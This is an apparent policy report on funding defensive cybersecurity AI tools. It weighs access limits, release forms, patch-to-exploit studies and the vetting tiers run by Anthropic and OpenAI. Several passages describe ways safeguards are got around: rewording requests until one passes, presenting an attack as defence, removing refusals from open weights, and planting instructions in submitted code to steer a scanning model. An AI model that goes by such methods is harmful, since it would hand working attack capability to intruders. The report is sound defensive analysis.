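# Restricting defensive AI tools to vetted defenders as a test for funding them

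## Why access is used to judge defensive AI projects

Defensive AI tools are systems built to protect computers, institutions or whole populations from attack. In cybersecurity, they search software for flaws, write fixes and watch networks for intruders. Many of these tools would also work for an attacker, because a system that finds flaws for a program's maintainers will find the same flaws for someone who wants to break into it. A funder therefore cannot tell from a project's purpose whether paying for it will make anyone safer.

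The access test is one way to decide whether to fund a defensive AI project, based on who can use what the project builds and in what form. It matters most when a project plans an access limit, which is any rule or technical measure that keeps a tool from people outside an approved group. This group usually consists of vetted defenders, who are people or organisations whose identity and defensive work someone has checked before giving them access.

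### One flaw, from discovery to exploit

FreeBSD is a free operating system that runs on many servers. For 17 years, one of its components for handling shared files copied a piece of each incoming message into a fixed space in memory without checking that the piece would fit. An attacker who sent an oversized message could overwrite the memory beyond that space and, with some care, run their own commands on the server. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses it.

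Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model made by the company, found this vulnerability and wrote a complete exploit for it, with no human help after the opening request. They had given the model the source code and a short instruction to look for a vulnerability. They also asked for exploits so that they could report the most serious flaws first. Several hours later, they had a program that took full control of the server.

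A FreeBSD developer, markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, made a small change that added a check that the copy would fit. This patch, meaning a change that removes a vulnerability, went out on 26 March 2026 with the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), which lists every supported version as affected and credits Nicholas Carlini "using Claude". According to *MAD Bugs*, by the security firm Calif, the firm asked Claude for an exploit on the morning of 29 March and had a working one by 5 p.m. Anthropic did not announce Mythos Preview until 7 April, so Calif was presumably using an older Claude model. The patch protected anyone who had installed it by then, but it was also what Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug", which attackers could use against anyone who had not.

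Defenders have real uses for exploits, so a funder can't separate defensive work from offensive work by funding only the search for vulnerabilities. In this case, the Anthropic team might have concluded from the source code alone that a standard protection blocked the attack, but trying to write an exploit showed that it didn't.

Developers can't count on a model staying bad at attack, either. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had described its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In an experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced them 181 times when the team reran the experiment. Carlini and colleagues say that nobody trained the model to do this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding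 and reasoning, which also made it better at writing patches. A funded tool that looks safely defensive because its underlying model is poor at exploitation can stop being so as soon as its developers switch to the next model.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that AI's potential for offence or defence depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and is not intrinsic to the technology. Their six factors include a system's raw capability, who can access it and how its makers release it. A funder can influence the last two before anyone builds the system.

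Most commercial models come with safeguards, which are trained refusals and automatic filters that block harmful requests or answers. A safeguard based only on the content of a request has trouble telling defenders from attackers, because a defender testing her own network and an intruder probing someone else's may type the same words. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a score for the "defensive benefit" of a request because some requests to perform an attack come from people checking whether their own systems would withstand it, and refusing them hinders that work. Without some knowledge of who is asking, a filter strict enough to stop every intruder would also stop many testers.

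Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If a model has open weights, anyone can download its trained parameters, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and run it without the filters.

### What the access test asks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, says that investors, like policymakers and researchers, "have to weigh" whether a defensive AI development will bring a net security benefit. It may instead tilt the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The report makes no policy recommendations and offers no procedure for this weighing, but the access test is one possible procedure.

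A project passes the test if approved defenders gain more from the tool than attackers gain when the access restrictions fail, compared both with releasing the tool openly and with not building it.

The two comparisons reveal different mistakes. Comparing a project with not building the tool shows whether the harm from leaks would outweigh the defensive benefits. The risk without the tool is easy to underestimate, since attackers already have other tools. Only the marginal risk counts against the project. Bengio and colleagues define this as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A flaw-finder weaker than a free model already online adds very little risk.

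Comparing restricted access with open release can show that a restriction is unnecessary. The US defence research agency DARPA funds a project called TRACTOR, which aims to translate old C programs into Rust, a language that rules out many memory flaws. Such a translator seems to offer intruders little, while every maintainer of old C code could use it. Restricting it to a few vetted organisations would remove most of its value and add almost no protection. A project that fails this comparison can still deserve funding, provided its builders drop the restriction.

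Researchers disagree about how much weight open release deserves. Carlini and colleagues point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input until something crashes. When people first ran fuzzers at scale, others feared that attackers would use them to find more vulnerabilities, and attackers did. Fuzzers nevertheless became a standard part of defence. The team expects powerful language models to do the same "eventually", though attackers may be ahead in the meantime if developers release models carelessly. Corsi and colleagues are less optimistic, arguing that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Neither group measures the balance between attack and defence. The fuzzer example is a single precedent, cited by a company that sells a model, and the coordination argument is general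 and may fail for particular tools. For a funder, the answer probably differs from tool to tool, and even if defence wins in the long run, a couple of years could be very bad before then.

Four parts of a project decide how it does on the test, and they can fail independently.

Defensive AI projects differ in what they give users. In an output-only release, users get a finished result, such as a patch or an alert. FreeBSD's users, for example, received a patch without needing to direct the model that had found the flaw. Other projects let users operate the tool through a service or give them a copy to keep.

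Who has access to a defensive AI tool determines who it protects. A maintainer of widely used software can protect millions of machines by fixing one flaw the tool finds, while a company that uses the tool on its own website protects only that website.

How long an access limit lasts also matters. Attackers may steal an approved user's password or the model itself, an approved user may share a copy, or someone may use prompts that get around the tool's safeguards. The failure rate is the chance, per month or year, that an access limit stops keeping attackers out. A project with excellent vetting but open weights has in effect no limit, since one recipient with a grudge could give the model to attackers.

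The last part is how defenders use their head start, the time during which they have a capability and attackers do not. This is easy to overlook because it comes after the tool is built. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Human experts had to check the serious reports before they were sent to maintainers, who then had to write and ship the repairs. A funder who pays only for finding flaws faster may therefore just add to the backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities.

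### Structured access

The idea of limiting access to AI is older than the tools that now make it urgent. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) started from a debate among AI researchers about what to publish. The debate had treated AI models as information and asked which pieces to share and which to withhold. Shevlane observed that a model is also a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information. Structured access does this by offering an AI system through a controlled service instead of giving people a copy.

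He argued that withholding information works badly for technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of know-how enables only the good ones. Users either know too little to run the technology or know enough to use it however they like. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive output. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online. Information is also hard to control because, once it is out, nobody can take it back and recipients can pass it on.

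A controlled service avoids these problems by combining two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what. They can be part of the software, such as a trained refusal, or they can be procedures. For example, a developer who doesn't want a language model diagnosing patients could remove medical text from its training data, or vet users and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building their own version. Shevlane insisted on the second kind because the first does little without it. If a developer trains a model to a high standard of safety but publishes the weights and training code, someone else can retrain it to be unsafe.

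Structured access can in principle work for software that runs on the user's own machine, if the developer disguises the model or makes it resistant to retraining. Shevlane thought remote services were a far better fit. With a remote service, the user never holds a copy of the model, and the developer can watch for misuse, close an account, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. A funder whose applicant promises "restricted access" may therefore want to ask early whether the restricted users will hold a copy.

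Shevlane's early example of structured access was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an online interface. He noted that OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for this, and funders will often see the same mix. A limit that keeps out attackers also keeps out competitors, so an applicant who sincerely wants the limit for safety may also welcome the commercial advantage. Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the companies that run the services. Shevlane answered that outside bodies could take over the access decisions, or governments could regulate them.

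Later writers mostly left those decisions to developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses Shevlane alongside Solaiman, who described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, and Seger and colleagues, who recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models. In all three accounts, the developer decides about its own interface. MAIAM would instead have regulators run the tiers of access. A funder could also make these decisions, with the advantage over developers and regulators that it can set terms before the tool exists.

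### Differential access

Structured access is meant to prevent harm, and a developer could achieve that by shutting out nearly everyone, which would be a poor result for defence. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes using the same kind of controls for differential access, which means deliberately giving defenders earlier or fuller access to a capability than attackers can get. On this view, some defenders should have better access than attackers even in the most restrictive case.

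IAPS describes three approaches along a continuum. The first, *Promote access*, suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer spreads the tool as widely as possible, perhaps as open weights, and may pay or train important defenders to adopt it. This approach also makes sense for a stronger tool when freely available models already match it, since restricting the tool would then slow defenders down without stopping attackers.

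*Manage access* is for the middle of the range and sorts users into tiers. In the framework's example, makers of major operating systems and large security vendors get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use it to write a demonstration exploit, but can't get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the public version. This takes a lot of administration, and it may need technical controls that nobody has built yet.

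*Deny by default* reserves a capability for very few defenders. IAPS intends it for systems that would give ordinary criminals the skills of a state's hackers, or that would find and exploit flaws too quickly for the usual process of private reporting and repair. The system's owner can still help people who have no access to it, for instance by running simulated attacks on their networks and giving them the results.

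The choice between the approaches depends mainly on how dangerous the capability is and how mature the defender is. The framework rates capability on a scale from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no cybersecurity skill) through apprentice and expert levels to 6 (a well-resourced state). If a model scores differently in different areas, the highest score counts. Maturity means the defender's ability to use the tool well and to keep it from being stolen. The more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to qualify. Another factor is how critical the defender is, meaning how much would break if someone attacked it successfully.

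The capability scale uses skill level as a stand-in for risk. A proper risk estimate would include how cheaply attackers could adopt the tool, what resources each side has and how much damage would follow, but IAPS chose skill level because those things are so hard to estimate. Two tools with the same score can therefore deserve different treatment. For example, an expert-level system for detecting intruders would help criminals much less than an expert-level system for writing exploits.

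Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets, but many lack the staff to run an advanced tool or to guard it, so the maturity rule also means they get access last. To partly address this, IAPS favours defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security contractors. It also warns of an "offensive overhang", its term for the exposure that builds up when limits hold defenders back while well-resourced attackers steal or develop the same capability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected companies and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing, which falls between the managed and default-deny approaches.

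### Who can apply the test

IAPS wrote for developers, but funders of defensive tools, such as grant-makers, can ask much the same questions. Bengio and colleagues mention seed grants of up to £200,000 from the UK AI Security Institute for projects that safeguard societal systems, and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. A grant-maker can write an access limit into the grant agreement and withhold later payments if the builder drops the limit.

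Venture investors have similar leverage through the terms of a deal, but their interests favor wider access. Restricting access shrinks the market, and a young security company short of revenue will feel pressure to approve more customers. Governments can fund research directly, as DARPA does, and encourage AI companies to give defenders early or discounted access to their models.

AI laboratories that give away usage credits have the most control over access, because the credits themselves provide it. A laboratory can see how a recipient uses its model and can switch the account off. OpenAI's *cybersecurity grant program*, for example, is a $1 million fund that awards grants in increments of $10,000, as credits for its models, cash or equivalent support.

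No funder appears to have published the access test as a formal rule. The nearest thing is probably OpenAI's eligibility policy for that programme, which excludes offensive-security projects and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan to license or distribute their work for "maximal public benefit and sharing". Unlike the access test, this policy sorts projects by purpose and then favours the widest possible release. That is fine for tools that help move old code into safer languages, one of the uses OpenAI suggests. But under the same policy, a system that could find the FreeBSD flaw would qualify as defensive, and priority would go to the applicant who planned to give it to everybody.

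## Releasing patches and findings instead of the tool

A defensive project can release anything from a patch, the narrowest option, to a downloadable copy of the model, the widest. Most applicants for funding will probably propose something in between.

### Forms of release, from narrowest to widest

| Form of release | What the user gets | What an attacker with the same access could do |
|---|---|---|
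| Patch only | A finished repair | Work out the flaw from the repair, then attack machines that don't have it yet |
| Finding or alert | A description of a flaw, or a warning about an intruder | Use the flaw before anyone repairs it, or learn which intrusions the defender can detect |
| Product with a fixed task | A way to submit code or logs and receive results | Submit other people's code and collect the flaws in it |
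| Service run by the vendor's staff | Finished work from people who operate the model | Trick the staff into testing a system that belongs to someone else |
| Direct prompting with safeguards | A model that refuses harmful requests | Present an attack as defence, or keep rewording requests until one gets through |
| Direct prompting with reduced safeguards | A model with fewer refusals | Ask for exploits openly, until the provider notices and closes the account |
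| Downloadable weights | A copy of the model | Remove the refusals, run the model unobserved and pass it on |

The last column assumes that the attacker has already got in, perhaps by applying under a false identity or taking over a customer's account.

The ranking of the staffed service is debatable. It could reasonably rank above the fixed product, because its customers have no direct access to the model and its staff may notice a suspicious job. But the staff can also take on work that a fixed product doesn't offer, such as breaking into a customer's network to test it, and a stolen report on that job would show an intruder how to get in.

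### The argument for releasing only outputs

When Anthropic began putting Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into security products, it argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. The company considers the risk "much lower" if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or an alert (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

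The protection comes from setting the task in advance. In the company's example, a partner's repair tool runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns a list of suggested patches. The user has nowhere to type a request for an exploit. Anthropic and its partners also check that the model stays within its assigned task.

This seems right about steering, except that a customer could still put instructions in the submitted code, which the model has to read. A fixed task therefore makes steering much harder but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic offers a plugin that runs similar scans on a user's own machine and treats comments in the code as material to examine, not as instructions. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* warns that this "isn't a defense against a hostile repository".

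The larger question is whether the outputs are safe to release. Claude Security, the company's scanning product, gives an idea of what they contain. A customer on an Enterprise plan chooses a code repository, and Mythos 5 scans it. The customer receives a list of findings, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. To make the fix, the customer opens Claude Code, a separate programming tool that runs on whatever models the customer already has access to. A person must review and approve every patch.

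Each finding also gives the file and line of the flaw, the damage it could cause and step-by-step instructions for reproducing it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*. A defender needs those instructions to confirm that the flaw is real, but an attacker would want them just as much. So although Claude Security withholds the model, its output reveals much more than a patch alone.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, sets terms for other companies that want to build on the models. The programme gives approved security workers access with fewer blocks. By default, they may use it only to protect their own organisation, and they need separate approval for each service or product they offer to customers. The terms distinguish three kinds of offering:

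- In a *managed service*, the approved company's staff operate the model. Customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed, and they never prompt the model or see its raw output.
- In a *constrained product*, customers use something built for defensive work, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic currently limits these products to its defensive tier of access and requires data retention.
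- An *unconstrained product* is anything else that customers use, such as a tool that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic isn't accepting applications for these yet.

A funder could copy this language into a grant agreement. An outsider can try the product to check that "customers can't direct the model or see its raw output", but can't check that "the tool is for defensive use" this way.

### Big Sleep and CodeMender

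Google has tried several forms of release with two of its systems. Big Sleep, which Google DeepMind built with the company's Project Zero security team, searches software for unknown flaws. Google keeps the system and picks the targets. Big Sleep finds and reproduces each flaw on its own, and a person verifies it before Google reports it. Çelebi (2025) described this process in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*, when Google announced the first 20 flaws. The reports go through Google's usual disclosure process, and the company's *A summer of security* points readers to a public tracker for the flaws it has disclosed.

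Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database engine that many other programs use. Google said that only "threat actors" had known of it, according to The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. If Google is right, the search deprived attackers of a flaw they already knew about without giving them anything new. Hackers had apparently thought the flaw worth keeping to themselves, which shows why findings about shared code need careful handling.

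CodeMender is a Google tool that writes software patches. When *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) announced it in October 2025, Google made only the patches available to the public. Google had contributed 72 of them to open-source projects over six months, and human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

By July 2026, Google was offering CodeMender in two forms. The narrower one works through OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that has tested open-source software for flaws since 2016. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in an enrolled C or C++ project, CodeMender writes a patch and Google attaches it to the private report it sends to the project's maintainers. Kilian and Ingram (2026) say in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google engineers review these patches during the trial phase and that Google withholds them from projects that restrict AI-written code. This is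 close to a patch-only release, although the maintainers also get the report of the flaw.

The wider form is a product for Google Cloud customers. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, describe an agent that scans code, builds a demonstration exploit, runs it in a test environment the customer manages, and then proposes a fix for a developer to approve. The customer chooses what to scan, which can be open-source or third-party software. In its *CodeMender overview*, Google Cloud promises that no Google engineer can read customers' data and that the company deletes session data within seven days. Companies with secret code will like this privacy, but it means Google has to rely on automated checks to notice a customer who is looking for flaws to exploit.

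Google's choice is easier to defend because this version runs on generally available Gemini models. An attacker could already prompt those models directly, so the added risk comes only from the expert instructions and tools Google has added. Google reserves another version, which uses a specialised security model called Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for a small set of governments and trusted partners. If an applicant describes a project as "like CodeMender", a funder still has to ask which of these arrangements the applicant means.

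### What attackers can learn from a patch

A patch can guide attackers, as the FreeBSD case showed, even though it looks like the safest output. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program, and the change often points to the weakness.

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that software could do much of the work of turning a patch into an exploit without a human expert. They took patches for five Microsoft programs and produced attacks on the unpatched versions of all five, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines that checked for a new patch to contact Windows Update. The researchers concluded that defenders should assume anyone who has a patch also has an exploit.

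Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) disputed this, objecting that the "exploits" Brumley and colleagues generated weren't working exploits. It argued that turning a patch into a usable attack takes many steps, and that the researchers had automated one of them in certain cases. The objection is reasonable, because they counted any input that made a program break a safety rule as an exploit, which is much less than taking control of somebody's computer.

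Language models have since closed much of that gap. The table below gives the results of two studies from 2026. It separates triggering a flaw, usually by crashing the program, from a full exploit that gives the attacker control.

| Software | Patches tested | Flaws triggered | Full exploits | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel (Pu and colleagues) | 100 | 56 | Not attempted | About 12 minutes and $2.49 per success |
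| Firefox's JavaScript engine (Xiao and colleagues) | 18 | 14 | 8 | First exploit in just under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours |
| Windows kernel (Xiao and colleagues) | 21 | 18 | 8 | All 18 crashes within six hours, about $2,000 per full exploit |

In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Riverside, used GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model. They gave it a patch and a test machine running the older version of Linux, with no internet access. The figures in the table come from one attempt at each flaw, and repeated attempts raised the total to 64. Failed attempts cost about $6 each, and trying all 100 patches cost roughly $400.

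Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) ran the Firefox and Windows tests at Anthropic and reported them in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. The table gives their results for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's publicly available models did much worse, even with their safeguards turned off. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, produced two Firefox exploits and no Windows ones.

These results overstate what an attacker could do in a day. The Firefox tests ran against one component, not the whole browser. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine. Real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, which make the models and security products it sells more attractive. Pu and colleagues have no such interest, and they also found that the early steps are now cheap.

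Even allowing for all this, patches reach users slowly by comparison. The Firefox repairs in the study sat in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before the company released them to users, and Firefox is one of the faster cases. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's machines and forces a restart on day 11. Pu and colleagues note that a Linux repair often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than six months, to reach the versions people actually run.

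For the access test, this means that keeping a flaw-finder secret doesn't stop people from using its patches to develop attacks. They can use a different, weaker model, as Calif apparently did with FreeBSD, because locating the flaw is the hard part and the patch already reveals where it is.

Not all of this risk should count against the project. A patch written by a person is just as revealing, and the only way to avoid publishing one is to leave the flaw in place for somebody else to find. An AI tool does increase the number of patches. Anthropic reports that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual. People who install updates promptly benefit, but hospitals with old medical devices and factories that can stop their machines only a few times a year may be worse off for a while.

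Patches can also be wrong, and a patch-only release makes this harder to catch because the recipient can't question the system that wrote them. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for 64 known flaws in Java programs and found that just over half used a fundamentally incorrect repair. On average, the patches scored 0.83 for keeping the program working but only 0.25 for fixing the security problem. Better systems exist. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes one called PatchAgent, which repaired over 90% of 178 real flaws by locating the fault, writing a fix and testing it in a loop. The studies used different flaws, so their rates aren't directly comparable. But a patch that keeps the program working and leaves the hole open is about the worst output a defensive project could publish, because it will pass the ordinary tests and draws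 attackers' attention to a flaw that is still there. Funders therefore have a good reason to pay for human review along with the patch-writing.

### When the code belongs to someone else

A flaw in SQLite affects everyone who runs a program that includes SQLite, so a customer who can submit its code to a scanner may learn how to attack those people.

Claude Security's terms let customers scan only code that they own and have the rights to scan, and exclude open-source projects outside the company's own codebase. The product also checks that a user's GitHub account belongs to the organisation that connected its repositories. That check confirms who controls a repository but not who owns the code in it, since people often copy open-source code into their own repositories. The ownership rule therefore seems to depend mostly on customers complying and on Anthropic noticing when they don't.

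The plugin version has even less of a barrier. Anthropic's *Claude Security* page advertises scans of "any repository you can clone", which includes nearly all open-source software. Like Google's general version of CodeMender, the plugin runs on models the user already has, so letting users scan any repository they can clone adds less risk than it would with Mythos 5.

A strict ownership rule would also hinder defenders, because companies depend heavily on code they didn't write and benefit from checking it before attackers do. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), participating organisations may scan open-source systems as well as their own. A builder could allow such scans in a fixed product and send any finding about shared code to the code's maintainers first, telling the customer only that a problem exists. Customers would have to wait a few weeks for some of the details, but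 the delay would leave a dishonest customer with very little to use in an attack.

### Partial remedies

*Private disclosure* means telling the people who can fix a flaw about it before telling anyone else. Google's Project Zero gives them 90 days to release a fix. If they meet that deadline, the team waits up to 30 more days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. Willis (2025) announced a trial addition to this policy, which Big Sleep also follows. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the name of the recipient, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline. An entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* table might show that Apple has received a report about its image-handling software, without describing the flaw.

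The trial addresses a delay that Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". The maker of a component may have a fix ready while the companies that use the component in phones or other products haven't yet included it. An early notice lets those companies prepare.

Private disclosure works best before the patch exists. Once the patch is public, withholding the written details for another 30 days probably protects users less than it used to. In the Firefox tests, the model triggered 14 of 18 flaws by working mainly from the code change, without advisory text or an example from the person who reported the flaw.

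*Hash commitments* let researchers later prove that they knew about a flaw without describing it at the time. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing the document even slightly gives a different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the document. Anthropic published hashes for many of the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found and promised to reveal the specifics once a fix was in place. Anyone can then calculate the hash of the released document and confirm that it matches, which shows what the researchers knew and when. Publishing a hash doesn't protect any machines, and it can't show that a flaw is serious, or even real, until the researchers release the document.

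*Coordinated release dates* are meant to stop one company's repair from exposing another company's users. If several products contain the same flawed component, their makers can agree to publish on the same day. Brumley and colleagues proposed sending every machine an encrypted patch, which reveals nothing, and later a short key that unlocks it everywhere at about the same moment. They also recognized that offline machines would miss the key and that everyone else would wait longer to use a patch they already had. Open-source projects are harder to coordinate because they often do their repairs in public. For Firefox, the exposure began when the fix appeared in the source code, well before there was a release to coordinate.

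*Automatic updates* shorten the period in which a patch helps attackers, and they seem the most useful of the four remedies against the speeds in the 2026 studies. Firefox downloads updates in the background and needs only a restart, and Mozilla now issues its small releases roughly weekly instead of monthly. Microsoft can install some patches without a restart. Automatic updates don't reach equipment that has fixed maintenance windows or software that only the manufacturer can change, including many industrial controllers and medical devices. A project that finds flaws in such equipment may need money to install patches more than it needs a better model.

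### Questions to ask about outputs

Big Sleep's builder chooses what it scans, while projects volunteer for OSS-Fuzz and can leave. Customers choose the targets for Claude Security and the CodeMender product. If customers choose, the applicant should be able to explain how it will check that they have a right to scan the code and what it will do when a scan finds a flaw in something that other people also use.

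The simplest way for a funder to learn what a tool's output reveals is to ask for a sample and show it to a penetration tester. A report that includes steps to reproduce a flaw deserves tighter control than one that names the affected file and offers a repair, and some users may not need the steps. If the output is a patch, the funder should also ask how quickly users of that software install updates, because the patch will help attackers until those users install it.

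Ideally, the first people to see a finding are only those who verify the flaw and those who can repair it. Applicants sometimes forget that their own staff, their contractors and anyone who can read their issue trackers may see it too, and a collection of unpatched flaws is worth stealing. Funders can easily gain the same early access by asking for detailed progress reports. They can instead ask for hashes, report dates and deadlines, and read the details after the repairs have reached users.

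## Choosing and checking the defenders who get access

Some defenders can't work from finished outputs. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems before a criminal does, has to direct the model herself and try something else when an attack fails. A project that serves such defenders needs a way to tell them from criminals.

Anthropic began by inviting a few dozen organisations whose software it considered most important, while OpenAI took applications from anyone willing to prove their identity. During 2026 each company adopted parts of the other's approach, and by December both were sorting applicants into tiers.

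### Invitation and application

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that received the unreleased Mythos Preview, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Many worked in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on.

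Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet security requirements before receiving the model.

This is a sensible way to hand out 200 places, but outsiders had no good way to check whether Anthropic followed its own rule. When the Financial Times reported a list of countries, the company declined to confirm it or to name the organisations, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) did name a few: Samsung, the login company Okta, NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

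OpenAI had opened its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) presented it as a remedy for filters that kept hindering honest security work. Individuals who verified their identity could get fewer refusals, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company said it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear criteria, strong identity checks and, over time, automated decisions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses the most sensitive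 capabilities.

Attackers can't easily get an invitation, because it is hard to pose as an organization like Microsoft. But the company can only invite defenders it already knows are important. Accepting applications brings in capable defenders the company hasn't heard of, though it also lets attackers apply.

### What OpenAI's tiers allow

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of what extra access allowed in May. In the first, a user asked for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user but wrote the exploit for one with trusted access. In the second, a user asked the model to run that exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even a user with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version OpenAI had trained to refuse less, built a program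 for attacking live sites and tested it on a practice server.

By August, OpenAI had put trusted access and its security products under the name Daybreak and split the access programme in two. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends that most defenders use Daybreak Blue, which gives them the company's general models with fewer filters. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including writing exploits and attacking systems the user has permission to test.

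The two kinds of access differ greatly in how often the model refuses. OpenAI counted how often each model complied with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, complied with 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse. The test measures compliance, not skill, and OpenAI both wrote the requests and built the models. Still, a funder whose applicant promises "trusted access for defenders" should find out which kind, because one can refuse nearly as often as the public version while the other rarely refuses.

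OpenAI set tighter limits on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, the top level of its own scale. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would release the model soon but keep its most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. They included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations and said it would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in how the model behaved.

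That widening hadn't got far by 30 November. According to OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, Blue approval alone still left Astra with its standard safeguards. Users got fewer refusals only if their organisation also had Red approval, which individuals can't apply for. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval as well.

OpenAI designed the programme to avoid choosing defenders centrally, but OpenAI now chooses the small group at the top. The two approaches may be consistent, because identity checks and automatic approval may be enough for a model that still refuses most requests to help with attacks, but not for one that doesn't.

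Anthropic, by contrast, made access easier to get. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that it was merging Glasswing with an older programme, under which vetted security teams faced fewer blocks on its less specialised models. Defenders no longer have to wait for an invitation. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, they apply to one of three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move into the top one without a new review for the models they already use.

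### One verification in detail

The tiers of the Cyber Verification Program give access to the same models but differ in which requests the safeguards block and what an applicant has to show.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
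| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

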